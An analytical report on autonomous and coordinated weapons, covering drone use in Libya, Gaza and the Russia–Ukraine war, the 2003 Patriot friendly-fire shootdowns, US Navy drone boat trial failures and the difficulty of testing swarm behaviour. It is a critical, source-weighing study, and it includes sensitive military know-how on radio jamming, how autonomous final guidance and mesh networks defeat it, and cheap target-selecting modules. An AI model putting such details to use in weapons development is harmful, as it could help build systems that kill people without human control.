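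Coordination among drones is no easier to establish. Several drones can strike at the same moment because they set the timing among themselves in flight, because planners gave them a common timetable, or because their pilots coordinated by radio. Even intercepted messages between the drones might only be position reports to prevent collisions.

The mission file, the software version and the log of the operator's inputs could settle the matter, but the side that launched the drone holds most of these records. Investigators might recover some of the same information from an unexploded drone if its memory is intact and they can read it. Kallenborn's *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025) proposes such forensic checks to detect violations of any future limits on autonomous weapons. But Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that where a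 weapon flew without a data link, there may never have been a video feed or an operator's log to recover.

### A threshold, or remote control with some automation?

There is a respectable argument that someone in Libya used the weapons' autonomous mode against people. The panel wrote that the weapons "were programmed" to attack without a data link to an operator, which is a stronger claim than that they could be. Kallenborn thought the passage heavily implied that machine learning had been used. One such attack would be enough, and in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), Kallenborn reduced the dispute to whether a single operator had decided to use the autonomous mode against people. A general assurance that operators give the final order can't rule that out.

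Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, was more sceptical. McDonald said the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". Rockets and howitzers were also firing in the battle, so even a confirmed death would be hard to attribute to a particular drone. McDonald's reading seems safer. The Kargu-2's presence in Libya is well supported, because Turkish sources confirmed it, but an autonomous attack on people, though plausible, is unproved.

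Such an attack would have been a first only in a limited sense, since the Harpy had been selecting radars as targets long before. Kallenborn argued that the new element was the use of a camera to pick out people. Recognition software could mistake a child walking down a street for a soldier, whereas the child would not emit the strong radar signal that the Harpy homes in on.

The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, called the drones used in Gaza "a true drone swarm" that made collective decisions, just after conceding that "not much is known" about the event. If the drones did adjust their movements to one another, they would meet the looser definition of Ekelhof and Persi Paoli. The most detailed public description, however, is of a network of flying sensors that found targets for other weapons. Such a network could considerably shorten the time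 between a launch and the response, but it isn't cooperative targeting, which Golden Horde's bombs carried out over New Mexico in the same month.

It still seems unsettled when an autonomous weapon first killed someone. In August 2026, without mentioning Libya, Small Wars Journal wrote that a Ukrainian drone test from about 2024 would, if confirmed, be the "first publicly reported" use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat.

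## Russia and Ukraine: coordinated drones in a long war

The war that began with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 has produced far more evidence about coordinated drones than Libya or Gaza did. By December 2026, some Ukrainian units were flying drones in groups of usually three to ten, with software that planned the routes and sometimes decided which drone attacked which target. Russia launches far more drones. Some of its newer models can reportedly find targets on their own, but there is little sign that they divide targets among themselves. Nearly all of these claims come from one of the two belligerents or from companies that sell the technology.

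### Jamming and the answers to it

Early in the war, pilots steered most small attack drones by radio. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone watches live video from its camera, so the drone needs one link for the video and another for commands. Jammers disrupt those links with radio noise. Other jammers block the satellite signals that longer-range drones use to navigate.

Radio jamming works best near the target, where the drone is close to the jammer and far from its pilot. In open air a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the pilot's transmitter and the jammer are equally powerful, a drone 10 kilometres from the pilot and 500 metres from the jammer receives the jammer's signal (10,000/500)² = 400 times as strongly as the pilot's. As the drone descends, hills and buildings often come between it and the pilot's aerial, weakening the pilot's signal further.

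A drone that automates its final approach no longer needs the link to its operator at that point. The operator marks a target while the video still works, and software then keeps the drone pointed at it even if it moves. Russian manufacturers were looking for help with guidance by 2023, when a co-founder of the drone maker Albatros told the Russian defence ministry about talks on a guidance system for FPV drones, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian autonomous weapons. By August 2026 the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law was selling a guidance module for as little as $150, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026). Russia also kept pilots in control by making the first large-scale use of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect.

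To navigate without satellites, a drone compares its camera images with stored images of the ground, as Tomahawk missiles did in the 1980s. The unit that does this in Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kilograms, but Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN report that a computer the size of a credit card is now enough. They say Russia has built such a computer into a module called Susanin, which is used on the jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 attack drones and the cheaper Molniya.

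According to Swarmer, the Ukrainian-American company whose software flew the missions, group control of drones was first used in combat in April 2024. Early in 2026 Russia lost access to Starlink, the American satellite internet service, and turned more to mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay one another's signals. By August 2026 Ukraine had developed faster interceptor drones, with automated final guidance, to catch Russia's jet-powered models. The Strategist calls this an arms race, though a cycle of measures and countermeasures within a war differs somewhat from rivals arming against each other in peacetime.

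### Why jamming both encourages and obstructs swarms

A drone that can lose contact with its pilot at any moment is more useful if it can finish its mission alone. In their study, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that without satellite communications or a chain of relays, long-range drones can attack only fixed targets whose coordinates planners already know. A drone that recognises targets by itself could hunt moving ones without a link, and they give this as the reason Russia is working towards full autonomy.

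Cooperative targeting, however, needs links between the drones, which have the advantage of being short. In the example above, the signal from a second drone 100 metres away would be (500/100)² = 25 times as strong as the jammer's. At one kilometre, the jammer's signal would be four times as strong as the second drone's. A tight group might therefore keep coordinating after losing contact with its pilot, while a group scattered over a city could not. In practice, the drones would have to be closer together than these figures suggest, because a jammer on a lorry has much more power than a drone's radio.

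Engineers can build radios that better resist jamming, and Swarmer has partnered with a company that makes them. But it is cheaper to let each drone act alone. Heavy jamming could therefore lead to large numbers of drones choosing their own targets without any coordination.

Mesh networks complicate the evidence. A relay radio found in a wrecked drone shows that the drone could pass signals along, but those signals may have been only a pilot's video.

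### One operator, several drones

*Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 6 November 2026) describes a technology that the ministry wants to spread through the armed forces. The operator marks an area on a map, and the system calculates routes for the whole group so that the drones don't collide. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without GPS. The operator sees them all in one interface, switches between them with a click, and takes manual control only in the final minutes.

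The announcement gives the example of the Da Vinci Wolves, an assault battalion that was among the first to use the system regularly to carry cargo. The ministry says the system doubled the number of deliveries within a month, but this is a belligerent's figure for its own programme. The ministry gives no totals, so the increase could have been from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000, and it doesn't say whether the battalion also received more drones that month.

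The ministry also writes that flying without GPS leaves the drones "invulnerable" to electronic warfare. That seems too strong. In the same announcement, the ministry credits secure communications with keeping the drones on course, and an operator needs a working link to fly the last few minutes by hand.

This is group control without cooperative targeting. One planner works out the routes, and a person finishes each flight. The main benefit is needing fewer pilots, which matters a great deal to an army short of people. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, gives the same reason for a similar arrangement in Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit that assigns one operator to a raid by five bombers.

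Having an operator control each drone's final minutes also limits what the group can do. If each drone needs the operator for its last three minutes, five drones have to arrive in turn, which takes at least 15 minutes. One person can keep up a steady flow of deliveries but could not drop five bombs on a defended target at once, which is one of the main military reasons for wanting a swarm.

### Swarmer: software that assigns the targets

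Swarmer's software goes further. A Wall Street Journal report of September 2025, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, gave the first detailed account of it. A Ukrainian officer told the newspaper his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, typically with three drones, and that other units had used it with as many as eight. Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, said tests had involved up to 25 drones.

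In a common mission, a reconnaissance drone and two small bombers attack a Russian trench. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, and the drones then decide among themselves which of them will release the bombs and when. The company also told the Journal that the drones can set the order of attack and adapt if a battery runs low (Cherevko, 2025, *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*).

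Alex Fink, Swarmer's president, gave investors more detail in a May 2026 call, transcribed in MarketBeat's *Swarmer Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). Groups grew from three drones to between eight and ten. In the early missions, the software flew the drones to the target area, a pilot took over to release the weapon, and the software flew them home. In what Fink said is now the main kind of mission, reconnaissance drones send video to an operator, who marks targets on the screen. Fink said the software, not the operator, then assigns each target to the attack drone with the best chance of hitting it.

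If Fink's account is accurate, this is cooperative targeting in combat. The drones face the same assignment problem that Golden Horde's bombs solved over New Mexico. The evidence is weaker than a test record because it comes from a vendor and one officer, but they agree on the main point, that software selects which drone attacks.

The sources agree less on who approves the strike. *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026) says that the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision to engage. In the officer's account, the operator gives the drones a zone to search and "the command to engage when [the enemy position] is spotted". The operator might give that command after seeing the position on the screen, in which case a person selected the target, or before the search starts. In the second case, the software would recognise the position and attack it without further input, which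 is the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

Kupriienko's summary in SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* was "You set the target and the drones do the rest." This fits Fink's version better, and a person probably chooses the target in most Swarmer missions. But Fink and Westlake were urging NATO governments to adopt such systems, and those governments would want to hear that a person stays in charge.

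Swarmer's best-known figure, its count of more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024 across nearly 50 military units, may include many flights in which no drones coordinated. According to the company's own profile on MarketBeat, drones carrying its operating system flew these missions "at varying degrees of autonomy". Fink told investors that the basic version of the current system handles encryption, messaging and video but includes no autonomy.

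SAN, reporting on the Journal's article, put the count at more than 10,000. A share filing from February 2026, summarised in Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Registration Filing summary* (2026), gave more than 100,000, and Fink and Westlake repeated that figure in September. The count rose tenfold within months and then had no published change for seven more, which suggests that the company changed what it was counting.

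Swarmer's revenue was only $20,325 in the first quarter of 2026 and about $216,400 in the second, when it lost $7.3 million, according to *Ukrainian drone software developer Swarmer increased loss to $7.3 million*. Revenue is a poor measure of use at the front, because the company generally books licence income only when customers activate the software. A larger contract may be a better guide. In May the Ukrainian drone producer Meta Bureau ordered about 16,000 licences for $2.86 million, but chose the full autonomy software for only some of its drones.

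### The V2U and the painted wings

The best-known claim of Russian coordination concerns the V2U, a winged attack drone that Ukrainian forces began to find in 2025. That June, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said the drone could search for and select targets using artificial intelligence. The agency reported that it carried an NVIDIA Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer made for running AI software, and probably navigated by comparing camera images with stored ones. The computer is good evidence that the drone could recognise objects, but it does not show what its crews let it attack.

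Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash", reported in 2025 that V2U drones were flying in groups, with wings painted in different bright colours. The colours may help the drones recognise one another by camera. If so, jamming their radios would not break up the group.

The paint may only help launch crews tell one aircraft from another, and drones that follow the same programmed route a few seconds apart look like a formation from the ground. Even if the drones do use the colours to keep their distance from each other, they may not be sharing targets. The painted wings alone do not prove cooperative targeting, though they make coordinated flight plausible.

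### Russian drones that hunt alone

The evidence that Russian drones select targets individually is stronger, and most of it dates from 2026. On 1 July Lenta.ru's *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота* (2026) reported that a Molniya had attacked a Ukrainian site without a pilot. Five days later a Molniya struck a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone had selected its own target, according to *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), an interview on drone autonomy in the Ukrainian news outlet LB.ua.

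Wreckage rarely proves a claim like this, as the Kargu-2 case showed. The finding would be far more convincing if the wreck had no video transmitter, since a pilot can't choose a target without seeing it. But LB.ua's summary doesn't explain how the analysts reached their conclusion.

Although Lenta.ru is a Russian outlet, its July story quotes Beskrestnov, who was by then advising Ukraine's defence minister, so it is not confirmation from the Russian side. A second Lenta.ru story, *На Украине рассказали об умных ударах российских «Молний» с ИИ* (2026), published in September, also quotes him, on Molniyas that search for and strike targets autonomously. The Strategist relies on him too for its report that Molniyas and a version of the Geran called the Seeker recognise targets, guide themselves in and use mesh networks, and that Russia is extending the design to Gerbera drones, many of which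 serve as decoys. Much of the public evidence therefore comes from one well-informed person who works for a belligerent government.

Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN say the Susanin module handles navigation, so it should not count as proof of target selection either. They treat finding and classifying targets as a more advanced task and name costlier computers, such as the Jetson Orin, for it. Their study may not be entirely disinterested, since Fink and Westlake mention a partnership between Swarmer and Molfar Intelligence.

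### The strikes on Kyiv

On 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv in daylight with drones that used an autonomous guidance system, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. One jet-powered drone hit a car park beside the National Opera. More than a dozen cars burned, the blast blew out windows during a ballet rehearsal, and the German embassy across the street was damaged. The next day a jet-powered drone hit the roof of a shopping centre and killed at least four people, and another drone killed one person in a block of flats. These details come from Skuratov (2026), in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report.

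The casualty totals for 2 December combine different cities and weapons, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole toll to autonomous drones. *Russia "terrorizes Kyiv" with attack drones in broad daylight, killing nine* (Shandra, 2026) reports nine deaths in its headline, but these may well include six people killed by a cruise missile at a bus station in Kharkiv that day.

Beskrestnov said in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026) that electronic warfare can neither bring these drones down nor redirect them. Skuratov gave a fuller account, in which a jammed drone's behavior depends on its program. A drone running the standard program keeps looking for a target as long as it has fuel, while one running another program strikes wherever it is.

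That changes what a defender gains by jamming. Pushing an ordinary drone off course over open country may save the target and hurt nobody, but over a city it may only make the drone hit a different building that nobody chose, and neither the Russian commander nor the defenders can foresee which. This is a clearer case of lost predictability than anything from Libya or Gaza, if Beskrestnov has described the programs correctly.

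Other officials described the strikes on central Kyiv as deliberate, and Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukraine's presidential office, accused Russia of openly targeting the embassies of partner countries. Rob Lee, a military analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute in the United States, saw a change of tactics and a greater willingness to take risks, because before September Russia had rarely attacked the government and diplomatic district by day. If a jammed drone hit a random building, that would not show that Russia meant to hit that building. Russia could still have sent the drone to the district on purpose and accepted whatever it struck, so jamming and deliberate targeting are compatible explanations.

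Kryzhanivska also reports that Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst, thinks the daytime strikes are live experiments in which Russia calibrates its camera guidance and checks the results in videos that residents post online. Daylight suits an ordinary camera and is otherwise an odd choice for drones that work better at night. But Luzghin infers the purpose from the pattern of the attacks, and he also names psychological pressure as a motive, which alone might explain attacks in the middle of the working day.

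Published accounts of the Kyiv strikes do not describe the drones sharing targets. Luzghin counted 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against the city in daylight over 48 hours. With about eight hours of daylight a day in December, that averages one every 15 minutes. President Zelenskyy also described drones launched one after another all day. Some may have flown together, but most seem to have been sent singly.

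The night raids are larger and use a wider mix of drones. According to the Ukrainian air force, Russia launched 77 drones at Ukraine overnight on 2 December, including 52 jet-powered drones as well as Gerberas and decoys (Rannou, 2026, *Russian attacks kill 10, injure 107, across Ukraine over past day*).

### What anyone has measured

There are remarkably few published measurements of what coordination achieves, given how many drones and cameras are in use in the war. The doubling of supply deliveries is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, but it doesn't measure the effect on strikes. Neither Swarmer nor the Ukrainian ministry has published hit rates comparing coordinated groups with the same drones flown separately.

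Danylo Tsvok, who leads the defence ministry's artificial intelligence centre, told The Strategist that the software that analyses battlefield video detects about 70 per cent of enemy hardware and takes about 2.2 seconds to detect a target. This could save a lot of time if people would otherwise search hours of footage. But detection is only the first step in a strike, and the 70 per cent figure does not measure how often the software mistakes other objects, such as lorries and tractors, for enemy hardware.

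Some of the early targeting systems did not work well, and buyers have struggled to tell which ones. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the chief executive of The Fourth Law, has called for standard tests of how AI-enabled drones perform in battle. Azhnyuk sells such systems and presumably expects to do well in them, but his point is fair.

Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN suggest that accuracy may hardly matter to an attacker with enough cheap drones, because sending more of them would make up for even a 25 per cent error rate. If errors were independent, two drones sent at one target would both fail only 0.25² ≈ 6 per cent of the time. The real figure would be higher because the drones share their software. At a 25 per cent error rate, about 15 of 60 drones sent into a city would also hit something other than their intended targets.

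The case that coordination speeds up attacks rests mostly on reasoning. An operator who can supervise five drones should be able to start more attacks in an hour than one who flies a single drone, and the software can presumably match drones to targets faster than a person could. Outside the units that do this, nobody knows how much it speeds up real operations. Defenders in this war have also lost some reaction time for reasons unrelated to coordination. A drone that flies twice as fast gives them half as long to respond.

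### Fast-spreading autonomy, or mass and human pilots?

Plenty of evidence suggests that autonomy is spreading fast. Tsvok counts more than 70 AI and computer vision systems in use at the front and more than 200 Ukrainian companies developing AI-enabled drones. Fink told investors that one partner company's final-approach software had been installed in more than 60,000 drones. In March 2026, soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described using Bumblebee drones from Swift Beat, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company. LB.ua reports that these drones can pick out a particular target, lock on to it and attack with or without a pilot. Parts cost $100 to $150, so price is no longer much of an obstacle.

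*Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis on the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, makes a good case that neither side has achieved real coordination at scale. Russia builds thousands of Shahed-type drones a month and mixes them with decoys to exhaust the defences, but the drones generally follow assigned routes, and there is no public evidence of hundreds of them redistributing targets after losses. Ukraine has real coordination, but only in groups too small to matter beyond the local battle. The analysis also points out that Operation Spiderweb, in which 117 FPV drones struck Russian bomber bases after 18 months of preparation, had a strategic effect without using a swarm.

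Both views are largely right, because they concern different functions. Software is quickly taking over navigation and the final approach, where jamming is most disruptive and a cheap module on a single drone is enough. Software has also begun to select targets, probably on both sides, though it is hard to establish how often. Cooperative targeting is well behind. The known Ukrainian groups have about as many drones as Golden Horde had bombs, which was six, and in November 2026 the Ukrainian ministry was still promoting a system whose final stage is manual. No one has published the share of strikes in which a pilot is involved to the end, but the evidence fits the sceptics' claim that strikes still depend mainly on large numbers of drones and human control better than any claim that swarms have taken over.

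McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, considers a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones plausible within a few years. This could happen with little cooperation between the drones. As long as both armies jam heavily, a drone that selects its own target and shares no data with other drones is easier to build than a swarm, and its commanders cannot recall it.

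## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the US Navy drone boat trials of 2025: how predictable are automated weapons?

A commander who can't recall a weapon has to know beforehand what it will do. Official inquiries have examined that problem closely in an older weapon, the US Army's Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and killed the three people aboard. The US Navy's drone boat trials of 2025 are less well documented and killed nobody, but they involved groups of machines. The weapons didn't divide targets among themselves in either case, so both cases are only analogies for swarms.

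### How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control van and several missile launchers. Its computer classifies each object the radar tracks, using the object's flight path and other characteristics. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, argues that Safeguard's logic suited Patriot badly because the lower sky is more cluttered and objects there are harder to identify. The Army first told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 because ballistic missiles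 arrive too fast for a person to manage each step, and after that war the Army trusted it.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition sorties in the 2003 Iraq war, a ratio it rounded to 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. At that ratio, a computer that mistook only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile would raise about as many false alarms as real alarms.

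The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado's flight profile as it began its descent matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have covered only the known threat from Iraq.

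Patriot then sent the Tornado an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, to which a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Tornado didn't reply, most likely because its IFF equipment had lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. The operators saw the symbol for a missile coming directly at them and fired.

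According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the difference matters because a crew with a minute could at least have asked a neighbouring unit what it saw. US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed its procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

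Commanders responded by having batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before any launch, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. As the interceptor neared the predicted position of the nonexistent missile, it turned on its own seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

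Hawley's account of the second shootdown differs from the official one. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported Central Command's finding that two Patriot batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. The published summary gave no further detail and, as Ricks (2004) noted in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, took more than 20 months to appear. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order, because there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls that hindsight bias and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. If his technical account is right, the computer reported a missile in empty sky, and the interceptor then found a real aircraft there. In that case, the computer never confused the jet with a missile, so better software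 for telling the two apart would not have prevented the shootdown.

### Missing data and too much trust

The inquiries attributed the shootdowns more to missing data than to shared data. The Defense Science Board found that the links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors were "simply not there", although many people had assumed that Patriot, the Air Force's radar planes and the Navy's air defence ships routinely exchanged and matched their tracks. The battery that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, and could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly with a wider picture of the airspace.

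Both inquiries also criticised how much the crews trusted the computer. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which is sensible preparation for a heavy missile attack. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, operators had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

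Hawley reports that operational tests before the war showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but software upgrades never fully fixed this and the crews' training didn't cover it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, but its tests never checked whether they could. Hawley had written a paper on the risks of automated air defence in 1992, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

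Specialists could therefore foresee that Patriot crews would trust a wrong classification, but not when this would happen or which aircraft they would shoot down. Hawley draws the same distinction for automated systems generally. Knowing the kind of failure is enough to justify redesigning the training, but not to protect a particular aircraft.

The Army changed its training and its chain of command for firing decisions, but when it tested new Patriot software a few years after the invasion, friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. A decade later he wrote that they still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Similar mistakes have occurred with other air defences. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, investigators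 found that a friendly aircraft had been falsely identified as an anti-ship missile. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many contributing problems, including strain on crews and equipment, so the shootdown shouldn't be attributed to automation alone.

Patriot's record against missiles in 2003 is a good argument for automation. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused any damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board called its missile defence a substantial success. Hawley accepts that people could not cope with a large missile attack without heavy automation. The shootdowns came from using software and habits suited to such an attack in a sky full of friendly aircraft. A weapon can pass every test against missile attacks without anyone learning how it behaves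 around friendly aircraft.

### Drone boats that stopped, and one that didn't

The US Navy wants fleets of unmanned boats that can move in swarms without constant human command. Reuters and the Wall Street Journal reported three incidents in its trials between May and July 2025.

In May 2025, sailors tried to launch 30 boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's software for controlling many machines at once. Boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Journal article excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The drifting boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews worked until nine the next morning towing them ashore.

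It is not clear how many boats failed. The excerpt reads as if all 30 did, but The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, also summarising the Journal, gives "over a dozen". Anduril said several boats were towed to shore. Perhaps the sailors launched 30 and more than a dozen stopped.

The other two incidents involved boats made by BlackSea Technologies. According to Jeans, reporting for Reuters in August 2025, a support boat was towing one of them when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention. Some weeks later, in July, a drone boat stalled during a trial off California. While officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat struck its side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water. One of the two was made by BlackSea and the other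 by a rival, Saronic. Reuters does not say how many boats took part in that trial.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both incidents came from a combination of software failures and human error. The software failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from other companies. Reuters does not say what the human errors were. After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, but the reporting doesn't establish that L3Harris's software caused the crash.

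The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the two incidents, and the Pentagon described its testing as "competitive and iterative". L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Navy told the Journal that the May exercise was handled safely, though four sailors had warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if the software was not corrected immediately. According to Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril replied that its engineers fixed the fault before testing resumed. The company added that the reported failures were a tiny fraction of the thousands of tests it runs.

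Anduril has a point, since trials are meant to find faults and a company that never failed in one would probably be testing too little. But the number of successful tests isn't reassuring if one fault can stop a whole group. The trials continued, and in July 2026 the Navy confirmed the first live-fire exercise for BlackSea's boat (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*).

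None of these boats is reported to have attacked anything, and nothing in the reporting suggests complicated swarm behaviour. A stationary boat was in the way of a moving one. Stopping is normally the safe response for a machine that has lost its instructions, but it was a hazard in the middle of a moving group.

### Why groups are harder to predict

Simple rules can produce emergent behaviour that nobody programmed. Suppose two munitions face two equally good targets, A and B, and each follows the rule "if the other weapon is heading for your target, switch". If both start towards A, both detect the conflict and switch to B at the same moment. They then detect the same conflict at B and switch back, and they may keep switching until they run out of altitude. A tester who flew one of them beside a weapon with fixed orders would never see this, because the rule works when only one weapon follows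 it.

An easy fix is to let the weapon with the lower serial number keep its target, but the designer has to discover the problem first, and the fix depends on each weapon having data on which others are nearby. In a larger group, one drone's change of course can also spread. One drone swerves to avoid a collision, its neighbours swerve to avoid it, and a drone at the far edge leaves its search area for a reason its own sensors can't detect.

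Errors common to every copy are a simpler and probably more frequent problem. If each of 30 boats had an independent 5 per cent chance of stopping, an average of 1.5 would stop in each trial, and the chance of 13 or more stopping together would be below one in a billion. If "over a dozen" is right, a shared cause is a far better explanation than bad luck, which fits reports of a single software fault. Testing one boat many times gives a fair estimate of how often a boat fails, but it does not show whether the others will fail at the same moment.

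Lost links increase the number of situations a group of weapons can be in. Six weapons form 15 pairs, so if the link between each pair either works or doesn't, there are 2^15 = 32,768 possible patterns of working links. Twenty weapons form 190 pairs, which gives more than 10^57 patterns. Many of these patterns make little practical difference, but some split the group in two, and each half may then assign a weapon to the same target. The Patriot battery without its communications equipment had a milder version of this problem, since it had to rely on its own sensors and on very broad criteria.

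Test results go out of date when an opponent adapts. The Tornado's IFF equipment failed by chance, but an enemy who discovers that a certain decoy fools the software can use it every time, so an error that occurred once in a thousand tests may occur in most attacks. Prediction is harder still if the enemy's weapons are automated too, because neither side can test against the software the other is using.

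### Five behaviours, twenty weapons

The number of possible combinations of behaviour grows exponentially with the number of weapons. If each weapon independently chooses one of five behaviours, such as searching, waiting or attacking, testers have five cases to check for one weapon, 5^6 = 15,625 for six, and 5^20, or about 95 trillion, for twenty.

A simulator that ran a thousand combinations a second would cover every combination for six weapons in 16 seconds, but would need about 3,000 years for twenty. Live testing is impractical even for six, since covering every combination at one flight a day would take 43 years, and Golden Horde completed three flights in about five months.

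If all the weapons in a group must follow the same one of five plays, there are only five cases, whether the group has six weapons or twenty. This is the best argument for playbooks, but the count leaves out changes of play. A group that can change its play at ten points during a mission has 5^10, or nearly ten million, possible sequences. The changes are also risky because some weapons may miss the message. While a group of six switches plays, each weapon may be following the old play or the new one, which gives 2^6 = 64 combinations. For twenty weapons there are about a million.

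The figure of 95 trillion is also too high as a measure of the difficulty. If the weapons are interchangeable, only the number doing each thing matters, which leaves 210 cases for six weapons and 10,626 for twenty. Real weapons are never quite interchangeable, because each has its own position and remaining range, but many combinations will be near duplicates.

Testers don't need to try every combination either. If they pick 3,000 at random and none fails, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in a thousand combinations would fail. That holds however many combinations exist, provided the tests resemble real use.

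Sampling is much less likely to reveal failures that are extremely rare but have many chances to happen. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times in 2003. If they did so two million times, the two shootdowns amount to one error per million observations. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon errs less often than that, testers would need about three million trials without an error. Those trials would also have to match the conditions of the war in which the weapon would be used, including its mixture of friendly flights, broken IFF sets and missing radios.

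### What the safeguards leave uncovered

Weapons with a playbook may still fail to carry out the chosen play, as happened in Golden Horde's first test, when they had the wrong software. New procedures can also interact badly with old ones. Keeping Patriot's launchers on standby was a sensible rule for people to follow, but with the system in automatic mode, an order to get the launchers ready caused them to fire.

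Limits on area and time limit the harm a munition can do. One that can search only four square kilometres for ten minutes can't hit a town 50 kilometres away, whatever its software does, as long as its navigation is accurate. If jamming corrupts its navigation, the area it searches shifts by the size of the error. The limits don't protect anyone who enters the area. The Tornado followed the published speed and height for its return, but according to the Ministry of Defence, the people who wrote those procedures had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were.

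Simulations like those in Golden Horde's Colosseum can cover far more cases than a test range. They reveal emergent behaviour, such as the endless switching between two targets, if the simulated weapons run the real software and the simulated messages arrive late, as real ones do. But a simulation includes only the conditions its designers thought of, and it may leave out the human operators. Hawley found that Army testers concentrated on hardware and software, treated operators' performance as secondary and measured it largely with questionnaires. He notes that operators new to a system often can't report what they don't know about it.

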